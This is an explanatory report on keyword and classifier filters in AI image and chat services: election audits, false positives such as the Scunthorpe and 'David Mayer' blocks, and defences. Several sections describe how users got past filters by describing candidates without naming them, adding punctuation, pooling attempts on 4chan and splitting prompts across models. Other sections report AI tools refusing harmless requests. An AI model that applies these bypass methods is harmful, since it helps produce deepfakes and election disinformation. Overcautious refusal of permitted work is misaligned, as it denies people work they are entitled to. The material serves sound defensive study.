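If a picture of Captain Marlow smoking appears online and demonstrably came from the image service, the incident proves that at least one request passed every check. It doesn't show how many other requests the service blocked, and it rarely reveals the prompt. Incidents also come to light only when somebody shares the result, so outsiders can't count the times a user got past the filter and kept the picture private.

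An audit supplies the missing total, but only for the prompts the auditors chose and the days on which they sent them. Small audits with perfect results are weaker evidence than they look. If a filter misses a share q of all such prompts, and each decision is independent, the chance that it stops n of them in a row is

(1 − q)^n

If 14% of prompts of a given kind get past a filter, an auditor who tries 20 of them still has about a 5% chance of seeing every one blocked. An auditor who sees all 20 blocked therefore can't rule out that about one in seven such prompts gets through. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need to see about 300 prompts blocked in a row.

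### A weekly audit of three image services

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, followed three image services through the last three months of the campaign and the month after it. The Princeton researchers, who had support from Microsoft, based their prompts on news headlines to cover subjects people were actually discussing. They collected headlines from 31 news sites of high and low quality and chose 200 about eight politicians: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, and four possible running mates for Harris (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear). The language model GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph, then wrote a paraphrase of that request.

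The resulting 400 prompts each named at least one politician. The researchers sent them all to every service once a week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024. They used the companies' programming interfaces, so users of the ordinary apps may have had different results.

| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Blocked | 1,227 (17.04%) | 1,063 (14.76%) | 0 |
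| Removed politicians' names by rewriting | yes | no | no |
| Both versions blocked, as a share of pairs with at least one block | 25% | 96% | – |

OpenAI's service, which ran DALL·E 3, rewrote the prompts it accepted. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still named a politician, and in most of those the rewriter had treated "Vance" as a first name. The rest of the text changed little. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, the weekly average never fell below 0.92. Removing a name barely lowers this score because the name is only a word or two in a long description, but the name largely determines who appears in the picture.

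Nearly all of the 83% of prompts that OpenAI let through reached the image model without a name, so 83% is not the bypass rate. Greene and colleagues also counted blocks and rewrites without scoring each decision as right or wrong. Many of the headlines were ordinary campaign news, and a service may want to allow a picture of a candidate at a rally.

The paired versions come closest to a test of rewording. Greene and colleagues write that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. Their other figures show that the 25% is a share of all pairs with at least one block. OpenAI treated the two versions alike in 80% of pairs, so it blocked exactly one version in 20%. Since it blocked 17% of all prompts, it must have blocked both versions in about 7% of pairs, which is roughly a quarter of the 27% with at least one block. A user whose first wording was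 blocked would therefore have seen the other wording blocked about 40% of the time. The paraphrase got through in the other 60% of cases, although GPT-4o had not written it to evade a filter.

The wording explains only part of that. OpenAI also blocked many prompts in some weeks and accepted the same text in others. Greene and colleagues suspect the automatic rewriting, which can make similar prompts less alike. OpenAI returned no rewritten text for blocked prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the block came before or after the rewriting. Sending identical text twice in the same week would have shown how often the decision changed by chance.

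The services also often blocked different prompts. OpenAI and Stability AI both blocked a prompt in only about 10% of the cases where at least one of them did. Someone refused by one company could usually have gone to the other, and StarryAI would have accepted everything.

OpenAI reported that it had rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the election. The figure shows that demand was heavy and the filter was running, but nobody can calculate a bypass rate without also knowing how many requests succeeded.

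### Stability AI's change before the election

Until late October 2024, Stability AI blocked almost none of the 400 prompts. Two weeks before the election, the share it blocked jumped to roughly 64%, 85 times the previous week's rate of less than 1% (about three prompts). It stayed high until two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's stated policy.

The overall block rate of 14.76% therefore doesn't match the rate in any single week. Four weeks at 64% would produce 1,024 blocks, nearly all of the 1,063 the researchers recorded. An auditor who tested the service in mid-October would have concluded that it hardly filtered politicians, but would have called it strict a week later.

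A short list of blocked names could explain the change. Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about the four politicians on the presidential tickets (Trump, Vance, Harris and Walz), compared with 31.5% of those about the other four. Some prompts about the other four also name a candidate, such as a headline about Kelly as a running mate for Harris, and a rule against Harris's name would have blocked those too. A list of names would also explain why Stability AI nearly always made the same decision on both versions of a prompt, since the paraphrases kept the names. This is still a guess, because the service's error message showed only that its moderation system had flagged the request, and a classifier with a new instruction about candidates could have behaved in much the same way.

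### A pairing rule or a term rule?

Only three prompts in the audit were blocked by the same service every week. OpenAI blocked one and Stability AI blocked two. Stability AI blocked its two even in the months when nearly every other prompt about a politician went through. Both named politicians. One came from a headline about a senator's family and mentioned drugs and sex, and the other came from a headline about an accusation involving sexual harassment.

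This result fits either a pairing rule, which blocks a politician's name when it appears with a sexual term, or a term rule, which blocks the sexual term alone. All 400 prompts named a politician, so both rules would have blocked the same ones. The name alone can't explain the blocks, because it did not trigger one before late October.

The researchers could have tested whether the names mattered by replacing the politicians with unnamed people and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If Stability AI still blocked the prompt, the names were irrelevant. If it accepted the prompt, the names mattered, though the cause could still be a classifier that is stricter about real people. Until someone runs that test, a rule against sexual words alone is the better guess, because it needs fewer assumptions and an image service has reason to restrict those words whoever the picture shows.

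Even the term rule doesn't fully fit the results. Stability AI let paraphrases of both prompts through in at least one week. Either GPT-4o's paraphrases had dropped the word that triggered the filter, or the filter wasn't looking for a fixed word. The prompt about the senator also mentions his daughter, which a classifier meant to protect children might flag next to a sexual term. The 96% agreement between paraphrases doesn't show which explanation is right, because it comes almost entirely from the four strict weeks, when names seem to have decided the outcome.

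The one prompt that OpenAI's filter blocked every time raises the same problem, though it had no sexual content. It described one named leader staging a coup against another. The filter may have reacted to the names together with the act, or to the act alone.

### Descriptions in place of names

The Princeton paraphrases kept the politicians' names, but two tests from earlier in 2024 used prompts without them. The companies have since replaced the models and changed their rules, but the tests still show how a block on names can fail.

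In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, tested 40 prompts about the coming US election on Midjourney, DreamStudio, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator. Half asked for compromising pictures of Biden or Trump, and half for false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. The testers entered each prompt in plain form, then edited it to get round the safeguards, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. A test counted as a failure if either form produced a picture that at least two researchers found realistic and misleading.

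The tools failed in 41% of the 160 tests. The figures for the two kinds of prompt differ sharply (DreamStudio's rate for candidates follows from its other two):

| Tool | Prompts about candidates | Prompts about voting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus produced no misleading pictures of candidates, even when prompts described the candidates instead of naming them. Each tool received only 20 candidate prompts, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%. Both tools failed on more than half of the voting prompts. A picture of anonymous people tampering with ballots contains no protected name, so a service that concentrates on famous people can miss it. Requests for such pictures also contain ordinary words that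 a teacher or a newspaper might use.

ChatGPT Plus was the only tool that produced nothing realistic from the plain prompts, so all 11 of its failures came after the testers edited the wording. The combined rates for the other tools don't separate prompts that worked because they were reworded from requests the service would have accepted anyway.

DreamStudio shows another weakness in this kind of score. It rarely refused a request, but its failure rate stayed fairly low because many of its pictures had visible errors. With a better image model and the same filter, its failure rate would have been higher.

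Before the center's second test, in mid-2024, activists had reported that Midjourney was blocking all prompts about Biden and Trump. The new tests covered both men and three European leaders. Midjourney still failed in 40% of the tests overall and in half of those about Biden and Trump, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. ChatGPT failed in about 3% of the tests.

The testers exploited two separate faults in Midjourney's block, sometimes just adding punctuation and sometimes describing the person instead of naming them. The block probably compared exact text without normalising it first, which Midjourney could have fixed in an afternoon. Stopping the descriptions would have required a check that recognises the person from the description or in the finished picture. Midjourney had already moved most of its filtering to an AI moderator by then, so the rule for the two names may have been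 a separate, hurried addition.

A test of rewording is only informative if the plain request fails, because nobody needs to disguise a request that a service accepts as written. The center also tested Grok, the chatbot on X, in 2024. According to The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*, the center again tried plain prompts first and descriptions afterwards, and found no effective guardrails. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, gave three tools the same 20 prompts, based on false news stories, that year. Grok produced a usable fake for 16 of them, Midjourney for 9 and DALL·E for 2.

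### The Microsoft Designer case

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge* (2024). The technology site 404 Media traced the images to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel. Its article *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* describes people there using Microsoft's image tool Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities.

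Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users had competed daily for weeks to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of popular image services, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. They shared the ones that worked. PetaPixel's *Explicit AI Images of Taylor Swift Traced Back to ‘Challenge’ on 4Chan* (2024) includes comments from a Graphika analyst, who said that Swift was not the group's most frequent target among public figures and that the group treated each new restriction as another obstacle to defeat.

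Laboratory bypass rates usually describe one prompt, or one user with a few tries. A group that pools its attempts needs only one success, which everyone can then copy. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, 300 of them will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs about 300 clean results to rule out a 1% bypass rate with 95% confidence. A company gains little time by adding a successful wording to its blocklist, because the group can soon find another.

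Microsoft first said that it was investigating and that its rules prohibited such images. It then strengthened Designer's text filtering. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, the company said that it had been unable to reproduce the images, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had "found no evidence that they were bypassed so far". It described the new filtering as a precaution, while 404 Media described the change as closing a loophole.

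The two accounts could both be true. Microsoft could not confirm that Designer had made the images on X, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, so some or all of them may have come from another tool. Microsoft's staff may also have failed to find the wording that worked. Or the filter may have followed its rules and allowed the successful prompts because they contained nothing those rules covered. A filter that lists "cigarette", for example, follows its rules when it allows "Draw Captain Marlow having a smoke". Its log would show the prompts it caught, but this one would look like any other accepted request, so a company could search the log for signs of a bypass and honestly report finding none.

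Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said the problem wasn't new. GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt* quotes his letter to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, which said the company had known about weaknesses in DALL·E 3, the model behind Designer, and their potential for abuse. The letter is evidence about what Microsoft knew, but it doesn't establish how anyone made the Swift images.

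Microsoft did not say what it had added to Designer's text filter. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*, the update was meant to stop images that resemble celebrities in explicit scenes. Microsoft could have tried to do this by blocking more sexual terms, more names, or combinations of the two. The public evidence shows only that the text filtering changed in some way, although the case is often described as an example of a name filter.

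The general problem has persisted since the models of 2024. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that security researchers could fairly consistently get recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nudity.

### Public figures in video

Video services also had to decide how to handle names in 2025, and some were stricter than image services. That October, the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that the results ranged from no restriction to almost complete refusal.

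OpenAI's video app Sora produced none of the fifteen people unless the person had agreed to appear and the user tagged that person's profile. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, including Vance and Harris. OpenAI said Sora was stricter because very realistic video and sound carry a greater risk of deception. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest services until a new release that month, which drew Biden, Trump and Swift. Grok accepted requests for all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Swift.

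All fifteen requests used the same kind of scene, so when a service accepted one person and refused another, the difference came from either the person's identity or chance. This is better evidence that services treat some names specially than a single refused prompt would be. But with only one kind of scene, the test can't show whether a service would have allowed the refused people in a less political one. Testing for a rule that blocks a name only in certain scenes would take at least two scenes for every name.

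OpenAI's two products also used opposite defaults. ChatGPT let public figures opt out by filling in a form, so somebody has to keep a list of people to protect. Sora required consent first, so its list contained the people it could show. If a famous person is on neither list, ChatGPT may draw them, while Sora should refuse. Sora's approach still depends on recognising a famous person whom the user hasn't named.

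Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got around Sora's rule and made deepfakes with the app within a day of its release. CJR describes its methods as more sophisticated than the Tow Center's plain requests, which failed. Neither organization measured how many determined users would find a way around the rule.

In one failure unrelated to filtering, Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests for images of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but generated someone who didn't look like him. The models apparently hadn't learned his face well enough. An auditor who judged only the pictures might have mistaken the poor likeness for a safeguard.

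### The election tests of 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots and image tools in spring 2026 and repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that six chatbots rejected false claims about elections when testers entered them as text. But every tool that the center asked for false pictures, video or audio produced some convincing ones.

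The testers began by asking chatbots to write a hundred prompts for such fakes. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the result in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts and said that election disinformation wasn't among its disallowed activities. Norden guessed that it was referring to its published instructions, which list subjects such as nuclear weapons. If he is right, the operator had written no rule against election disinformation for the testers to get around.

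Other safeguards failed when work passed from one system to another. The slower, more deliberate version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only if it was visibly marked as fictional, but the faster version then removed the mark. In another test, a tool from the video company Runway drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Google's Gemini then put the ballots back into the finished picture.

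This is the problem of split prompts on a larger scale. The two halves went to different models, and in the Runway case to different companies. Gemini's filter could inspect the second request and the uploaded picture, but not the original prompt. Even with a wider window, a rule that looks for two terms together can't match them when each company receives only one.

By October, OpenAI had closed the gap between its two versions. The faster one answered the memo request with a cartoon, and the slower one refused. ChatGPT now answered all the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had sometimes produced realistic fakes. Ahmed presents this as proof that modest changes can work. A cartoon of ballot tampering is much harder to pass off as evidence, so the operator doesn't have to recognise every forbidden request by its words.

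Some other companies' safeguards weakened. Meta AI made a picture of a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures looked more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), though an invisible one remained. The remaining tools had changed little. As with Stability AI two years earlier, one month's results did not reliably predict the next month's, and this time some filters became looser as the election approached.

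The Brennan Center had singled out OpenAI for its improvement. But within a week of the center's report, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that the company's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

The results probably differ because the Brennan Center's prompts concerned election fraud, while NewsGuard's concerned individual candidates. In March 2024 ChatGPT Plus had shown the reverse pattern, producing no misleading pictures of candidates but failing 55% of the tests about voting. OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on public figures before NewsGuard's test, when it introduced the opt-out form in 2025. Some of NewsGuard's 80% may therefore come from requests that OpenAI no longer tries to block by name. If so, a longer list of blocked names would enforce a policy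 the company has dropped.

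## Whom do these filters block by mistake?

Most audits check for forbidden pictures that get through, but filters also block harmless requests. A filter may block someone every day because their name is on its blocklist or contains a word that is.

### The Scunthorpe problem

In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't open accounts with the internet provider AOL. The town's name contains a four-letter obscenity, and AOL's filter looked for it inside longer words. Tedium (2016) reports that customer support told one resident that, for AOL's purposes, he now lived in "Sconthorpe". This kind of error has since been known as the Scunthorpe problem.

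Filters also block people whose surnames contain a banned string of letters. ABC News' *Dr. Libshitz Can't Get an E-Mail Address* reports that the American phone company Verizon refused a man an email address containing his surname in 2008. Hotmail at first told a Scot named Cockburn to spell his name with a zero, a trick spammers also use. In May 2020 Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, off its list of trending topics while he dominated the news. Misspellings of his name trended instead, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*.

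Word-boundary matching prevents most of these errors, but it doesn't help when the listed word itself has innocent uses. In 1995 AOL banned the word "breast", then backed down after breast cancer patients protested for several days (ACLU, *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy*, 1995). An operator can add exceptions, but only after somebody notices the problem. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium renamed a fictional god because automatic filters kept detecting a racial slur in the old name.

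### Names that match the wrong person

Suppose a user of the invented image service types "Draw a birthday card for Dave Marlow, who has given up cigarettes". "Marlow" and "cigarettes" are five words apart, so the rule meant for the cartoon captain blocks the card. The operator could list only "Captain Marlow", but the filter would then miss every prompt that calls the captain just "Marlow".

ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) points out that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The block also let strangers interrupt other people's work. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, put the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. The blocked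 names didn't cause this problem in OpenAI's API, so the filter was probably part of the ChatGPT product rather than the model.

Developers have posted similar complaints about Google's models on its forums. These are anecdotes, and some are stronger than others:

- rhystic1, in *False Positive*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked most prompts containing "Rapi", the name of a game character, and suspected that it resembled a banned word. The prompt worked without the name. A forum member couldn't reproduce the block, and it later disappeared.
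- A developer called SangYeon_Lee found that Gemini gave no answer to text containing either a Korean personal name or an ordinary Korean word meaning "sharing or", which can also be a name. Another forum member reproduced the problem with the adjustable safety settings turned off.
- Mr_Who_Are_You, in *False Prompt Blocks*, wrote that "adolescent", "boy" and similar words caused any prompt to fail, but gave no example.
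- pfc, in *Increasing 'PROHIBITED_CONTENT' Errors with gemini-2.5-pro Model*, reported a block on "Slm", a Turkish abbreviation for "hello". A forum member who tried it got a normal answer.

The Korean report is the strongest because a second person saw the same result. The Rapi report may not show a plain name match, though it looks like one. The full request was 2,654 tokens long and included character descriptions that mentioned flirting, guns and violent outbursts. If this text had already brought a classifier close to its threshold, one more word might have been enough to trigger the block.

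### Texts that need both words

A rule that blocks a name paired with a term is especially likely to block, by mistake, people who write about the forbidden subject. A newspaper can't report that Captain Marlow's owner has banned him from smoking without mentioning both the captain and smoking. A teacher may want a picture for a lesson on cartoons in old tobacco advertising, and a satirist may want to draw the captain coughing.

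WeChat's coronavirus rules blocked many neutral and factual messages. Of the 516 blocked combinations that Citizen Lab found by sending news articles as test messages, 51 referred neutrally to government policies and 23 contained factual information about the disease. These make up 14% of the total, not counting the many neutral references among the 192 combinations about national leaders. One combination matched a court notice warning that people who deliberately spread the virus could face the death penalty. Another consisted of "US Centers for Disease Control" and "coronavirus". A screenshot published by the press freedom group CPJ (2020) shows messages with those two terms failing to arrive.

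The share of neutral rules on WeChat's full list may be lower than 14%, because the researchers tested more articles from Chinese state media than from other sources. It is also unclear how many of these blocks the company would consider mistakes. Citizen Lab suggests that Chinese platforms may block too much to avoid official reprimands.

Some operators narrow their lists. The Chinese streaming platform YY blocked 45 terms on 31 December 2019 and unblocked five of them, including "pneumonia patient", six weeks later. The unblocked terms averaged 4.3 characters, and the remaining ones averaged 5.9. Citizen Lab thinks YY may have found the shorter terms too broad.

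Trained models can also refuse factual text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* used mainly Wikipedia articles and found that GPT-5 cited content policy much more often than earlier models. In one case, GPT-5 declined to repeat a text because it contained derogatory stereotypes and offered a paraphrase without them, but a historian studying those stereotypes would need the original.

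### What image services refuse

For *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Riccio, Curto and Oliver sent 161 prompts to five image models and encountered some form of censorship in about 24% of the 805 attempts. They chose subjects that can carry social stigma, such as illness, poverty and childbirth. A few of the subjects, such as drug dealing, involved crimes, so the 24% is not a false positive rate.

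The clearest sign of a word list came from prompts about art. All five models rejected every prompt containing "nude" or a related word, even one for a picture of visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Requests for new versions of famous works that avoided those words could still produce nudes, which the prompt check was presumably meant to stop. Riccio and colleagues infer that the check was probably matching keywords.

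Other decisions are harder to explain with any published policy. Four of the five models rejected a prompt for a breastfeeding baby, and four rejected one for a pole dancer, but none rejected one for a mafia boss. The researchers didn't repeat their prompts, so chance may account for some of the differences.

More recent image models vary just as widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Google's figure was 44.0% for prompts about race. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", though it may have had good reason to refuse other prompts in a test of stereotypes.

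*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes similar problems with fiction. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The chatbot Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". Some refused requests worked when retried, while others needed a note saying that the content was fictitious, which anyone with a harmful purpose could also add.

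### How many blocks are mistakes?

When few prompts break the rules, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even if the filter is fairly accurate. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and its filter blocks 80% of these and 1% of the rest. It then blocks 800 prompts correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so only about 7% of its blocks are correct.

In general, if v is the share of prompts that break the rules, b the share of those that the filter blocks, and f the share of harmless prompts that it blocks,

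share of blocks that are right = vb / (vb + (1 − v)f)

If half the prompts broke the rules, as in some laboratory tests, almost 99% of the prompts blocked by the same filter would be actual violations. An operator who knows only the test result could badly underestimate how many innocent users the filter will block.

Narrowing the rule reduces mistaken blocks but lets more violations through. The table uses invented rates for three versions of the rule against pictures of Captain Marlow smoking, again with one million prompts, 1,000 of which are violations.

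| Rule | Violations caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cigarette" anywhere | 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| "Marlow" and "cigarette" in the same prompt | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| "Marlow" within five words of "cigarette" | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Requiring the name spares 8,991 harmless prompts but misses 200 more violations, or about 45 prompts spared for each extra miss. Also requiring the five-word window spares only 4.5 for each extra miss. An operator who considers one picture of Marlow smoking as bad as ten mistaken blocks should therefore require the name but not the window. For sexual images of real people, the operator might accept thousands of mistaken blocks for each picture stopped, and keep the broadest rule.

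The average also doesn't show which users are blocked by mistake. If the 1% were spread evenly, someone who sends 20 prompts a day would be blocked by mistake about once every five days. In practice, a nurse who makes leaflets about giving up smoking would constantly trigger the first rule, while most other users would never notice it. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025) points to a similar pattern in older moderation systems, which have a history of wrongly flagging content by and about marginalised groups.

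### What users learn from a refusal

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the University of Chicago study mentioned earlier, examined how companies explain the rules of 14 generative AI tools and how users experience those rules. The researchers collected the tools' policies in late 2024 and found the rules on forbidden content scattered over terms of service, help pages and other documents. Policies for seven of the tools mentioned automated filters, usually without technical detail. Only five tools' policies clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned restricted accounts, not blocked prompts. The image service DreamStudio advised users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

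Gao and colleagues then analysed 130 Reddit posts, with 3,839 comments, about six tools. Users generally reported that the tools stopped plainly malicious requests, and some were grateful. But users of five of the tools complained that harmless requests failed, and users of five complained about unclear explanations. One person who wanted a portrait from DALL·E reported that the service banned "headshot", which can also mean a shot to the head. People are more likely to post when something has gone wrong, so the study can't show how common such errors are.

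None of the image services that blocked particular words published a list of them. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported getting nonsensical explanations when they asked why a prompt was blocked, probably because the model often has no information about why a separate filter blocked it and generates a plausible reason instead.

Users can also lose their accounts when filters repeatedly block them by mistake, because some services count blocked prompts as violations. One person needed five months to recover an account after bans linked to DALL·E. Another received so many warnings "for nothing" that they stopped using the tool.

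Google gives developers slightly more information through short codes. The message Parakh_Agarwal quotes in *Getting PROHIBITED_CONTENT error with Gemini 3 pro API* links to Google's general policy and a feedback page but doesn't identify the rule. In *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, someone translating a collection of texts, including a lesson plan, also received the code "BLOCKLIST". That code suggests a word list, but the user still has to find the word. A third code, "OTHER", is even less informative, though one developer in *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help* believes it usually marks a false positive.

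### Should operators explain their blocks?

Telling users why a prompt was blocked helps an innocent user correct it or challenge the decision, but it also helps someone who wants the forbidden picture choose different words. A more detailed reason reveals more about the filter, as these possible messages from the invented service show.

| Message | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| "We can't make this picture." | nothing |
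| "This request breaks our content policy." | that the cause wasn't a technical fault |
| "We can't show Captain Marlow smoking." | the policy |
| "'Marlow' is too close to 'cigarette'." | the words to change or move apart |

Gao and colleagues recommend telling users at which stage a request failed and which rule it may have broken, and publishing complete lists of banned words. They base this on users' frustration, and didn't measure how much a published list would help people evade the filter. If the list is fixed, publishing it would probably help them a good deal, since replacing a banned word with one synonym is often enough to get past the filter.

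Keeping the list secret gives limited protection because users can work out a rule by testing parts of a blocked prompt, as Citizen Lab did with WeChat. An operator can deter such testing by suspending accounts after several blocks, but this also punishes innocent users who are trying to find out why they were blocked. One person in the Reddit study complained of rewriting a message ten times to find the blocked words.

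The third message in the table is a reasonable compromise when the policy is already public. Dave Marlow's family would see that the filter had mistaken him for the captain, and someone trying to evade the rule would learn only what the service's terms already state. The message works less well if the policy is secret, or if a classifier made the decision and nobody can say which rule the prompt broke.

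Explaining why a real person's name is blocked could also reveal something private, such as that someone had complained or threatened to sue. OpenAI's spokesman told a reporter that the company didn't comment on individual cases and that ChatGPT might withhold information to protect people's privacy, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But OpenAI had already called the block on "David Mayer" a mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that several other names remained blocked after that fix. Outsiders could reasonably guess that those blocks were deliberate. To prevent such guesses, a company would have to give the same answer about every name, but then people whose names were blocked by mistake would never find out that it was a mistake.

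## Which defences work better, and is there a limit to what a filter can catch?

Users disguise prompts mainly by altering the spelling, rewording the request, splitting it up, or encoding or translating it. Correcting the spelling before matching takes little computation, but it doesn't help with reworded or split prompts. A filter can catch more of those by checking the prompt's meaning, the finished picture or the whole conversation. These checks take longer, and their mistakes are harder to predict.

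### Approximate matching

Approximate matching can catch misspellings such as "cigarete", where normalisation doesn't restore the missing letter. The filter counts how many letters it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one word into another, and treats the two as the same word if the number is low. "Cigarete" is one edit from "cigarette", so a filter that tolerates one edit catches it. This setting also happens to catch the German prompt, because "Zigarette" is one edit away too, but it misses the Italian "sigaretta", which is two edits away.

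The tolerance also creates false positives. "Marlow" is one edit from Harlow, another English town, and from Marlowe, the Elizabethan playwright. Short words are worse, since "pie" would match "pig", "tie" and "pine". An operator could allow edits only in words of eight letters or more, so the filter would still catch misspellings of "cigarette" but not of "Marlow". The tolerance adds very little delay, but it catches only small spelling changes. No sensible number of allowed edits would match "having a smoke" to "cigarette".

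### Checking the meaning of a prompt

One way to compare meanings is to use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The filter stores vectors for forbidden phrases and measures how closely the prompt's vector a lines up with each stored vector b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The filter flags the prompt if any result exceeds a threshold. "Having a smoke" should score high against "smoking a cigarette", but "refusing a cigarette" may too, because the measure mostly reflects a text's topic.

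A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can make that distinction. The operator writes a statement, such as "Captain Marlow is smoking", and the model estimates whether the prompt implies it. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) set up such a check for sexual and violent prompts without training it on examples. They chose a threshold of 0.95 to balance misses against false positives, and 0.8 for uses where a miss would be worse.

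El Khader and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on about 250,000 prompts, 60% of them harmless. The smallest has 67 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of a small chat model. They report that their filter beat four others by 8% in precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe) and 14% in recall (the share of unsafe prompts that it flags). They checked prompts rather than images because they expected a short prompt to take less computation to process, and because the same filter can protect a video model.

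A classifier learns only the subjects in its training data. DiffGuard's unsafe examples came from sources such as film-content warnings, abusive comments and captions of explicit pictures. A cartoon sailor with a cigarette resembles none of these, so the filter would probably let him through. To block him, the operator would have to train the filter on examples of Marlow or use a language model that can read the policy.

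Meaning checks work best against synonyms, as Latent Guard's results suggest, and against words placed far apart. They can also handle translation and common encodings if the model has learned them. They miss descriptions of characters the model hasn't learned to recognise, and checks that process one message at a time miss requests split across several.

### Rewriting the prompt

A rewriter might change "Captain Marlow having a smoke" to "Captain Marlow looking out to sea" instead of blocking it. If the filter flags a prompt by mistake, the user may find an altered picture less annoying than a refusal, but the rewriter can also remove the point of the request.

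He and colleagues found that rewriting alone still left many characters recognisable, and that adding a negative prompt helped a lot. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) reports similar gains. When prompts named 50 famous characters, a detector found between 28.0 and 41.3 of them in the pictures, depending on the image model. After rewriting, with a negative prompt made of the name and five associated keywords, it found between 1.3 and 6.7. A new method, PREGen, generally did better still. Its pictures kept the character's common features and dropped the distinctive ones, which for Marlow might mean a sailor in a coat but no one-eyed gull.

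The service has to identify the character before it can build that negative prompt. A language model can often work out the character's name from a description, so this defence also covers some prompts that don't include the name.

The Marlow service differs because it is meant to draw the captain. Its operator could attach a negative prompt of "cigarette, pipe, smoke" to every request that names him. The user's wording for smoking would then matter much less, and the filter wouldn't need to infer what the user meant. But the anti-smoking poster would lose its cigarette, and a request that described Marlow without naming him would avoid the negative prompt unless the service identified him.

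### Checking the picture

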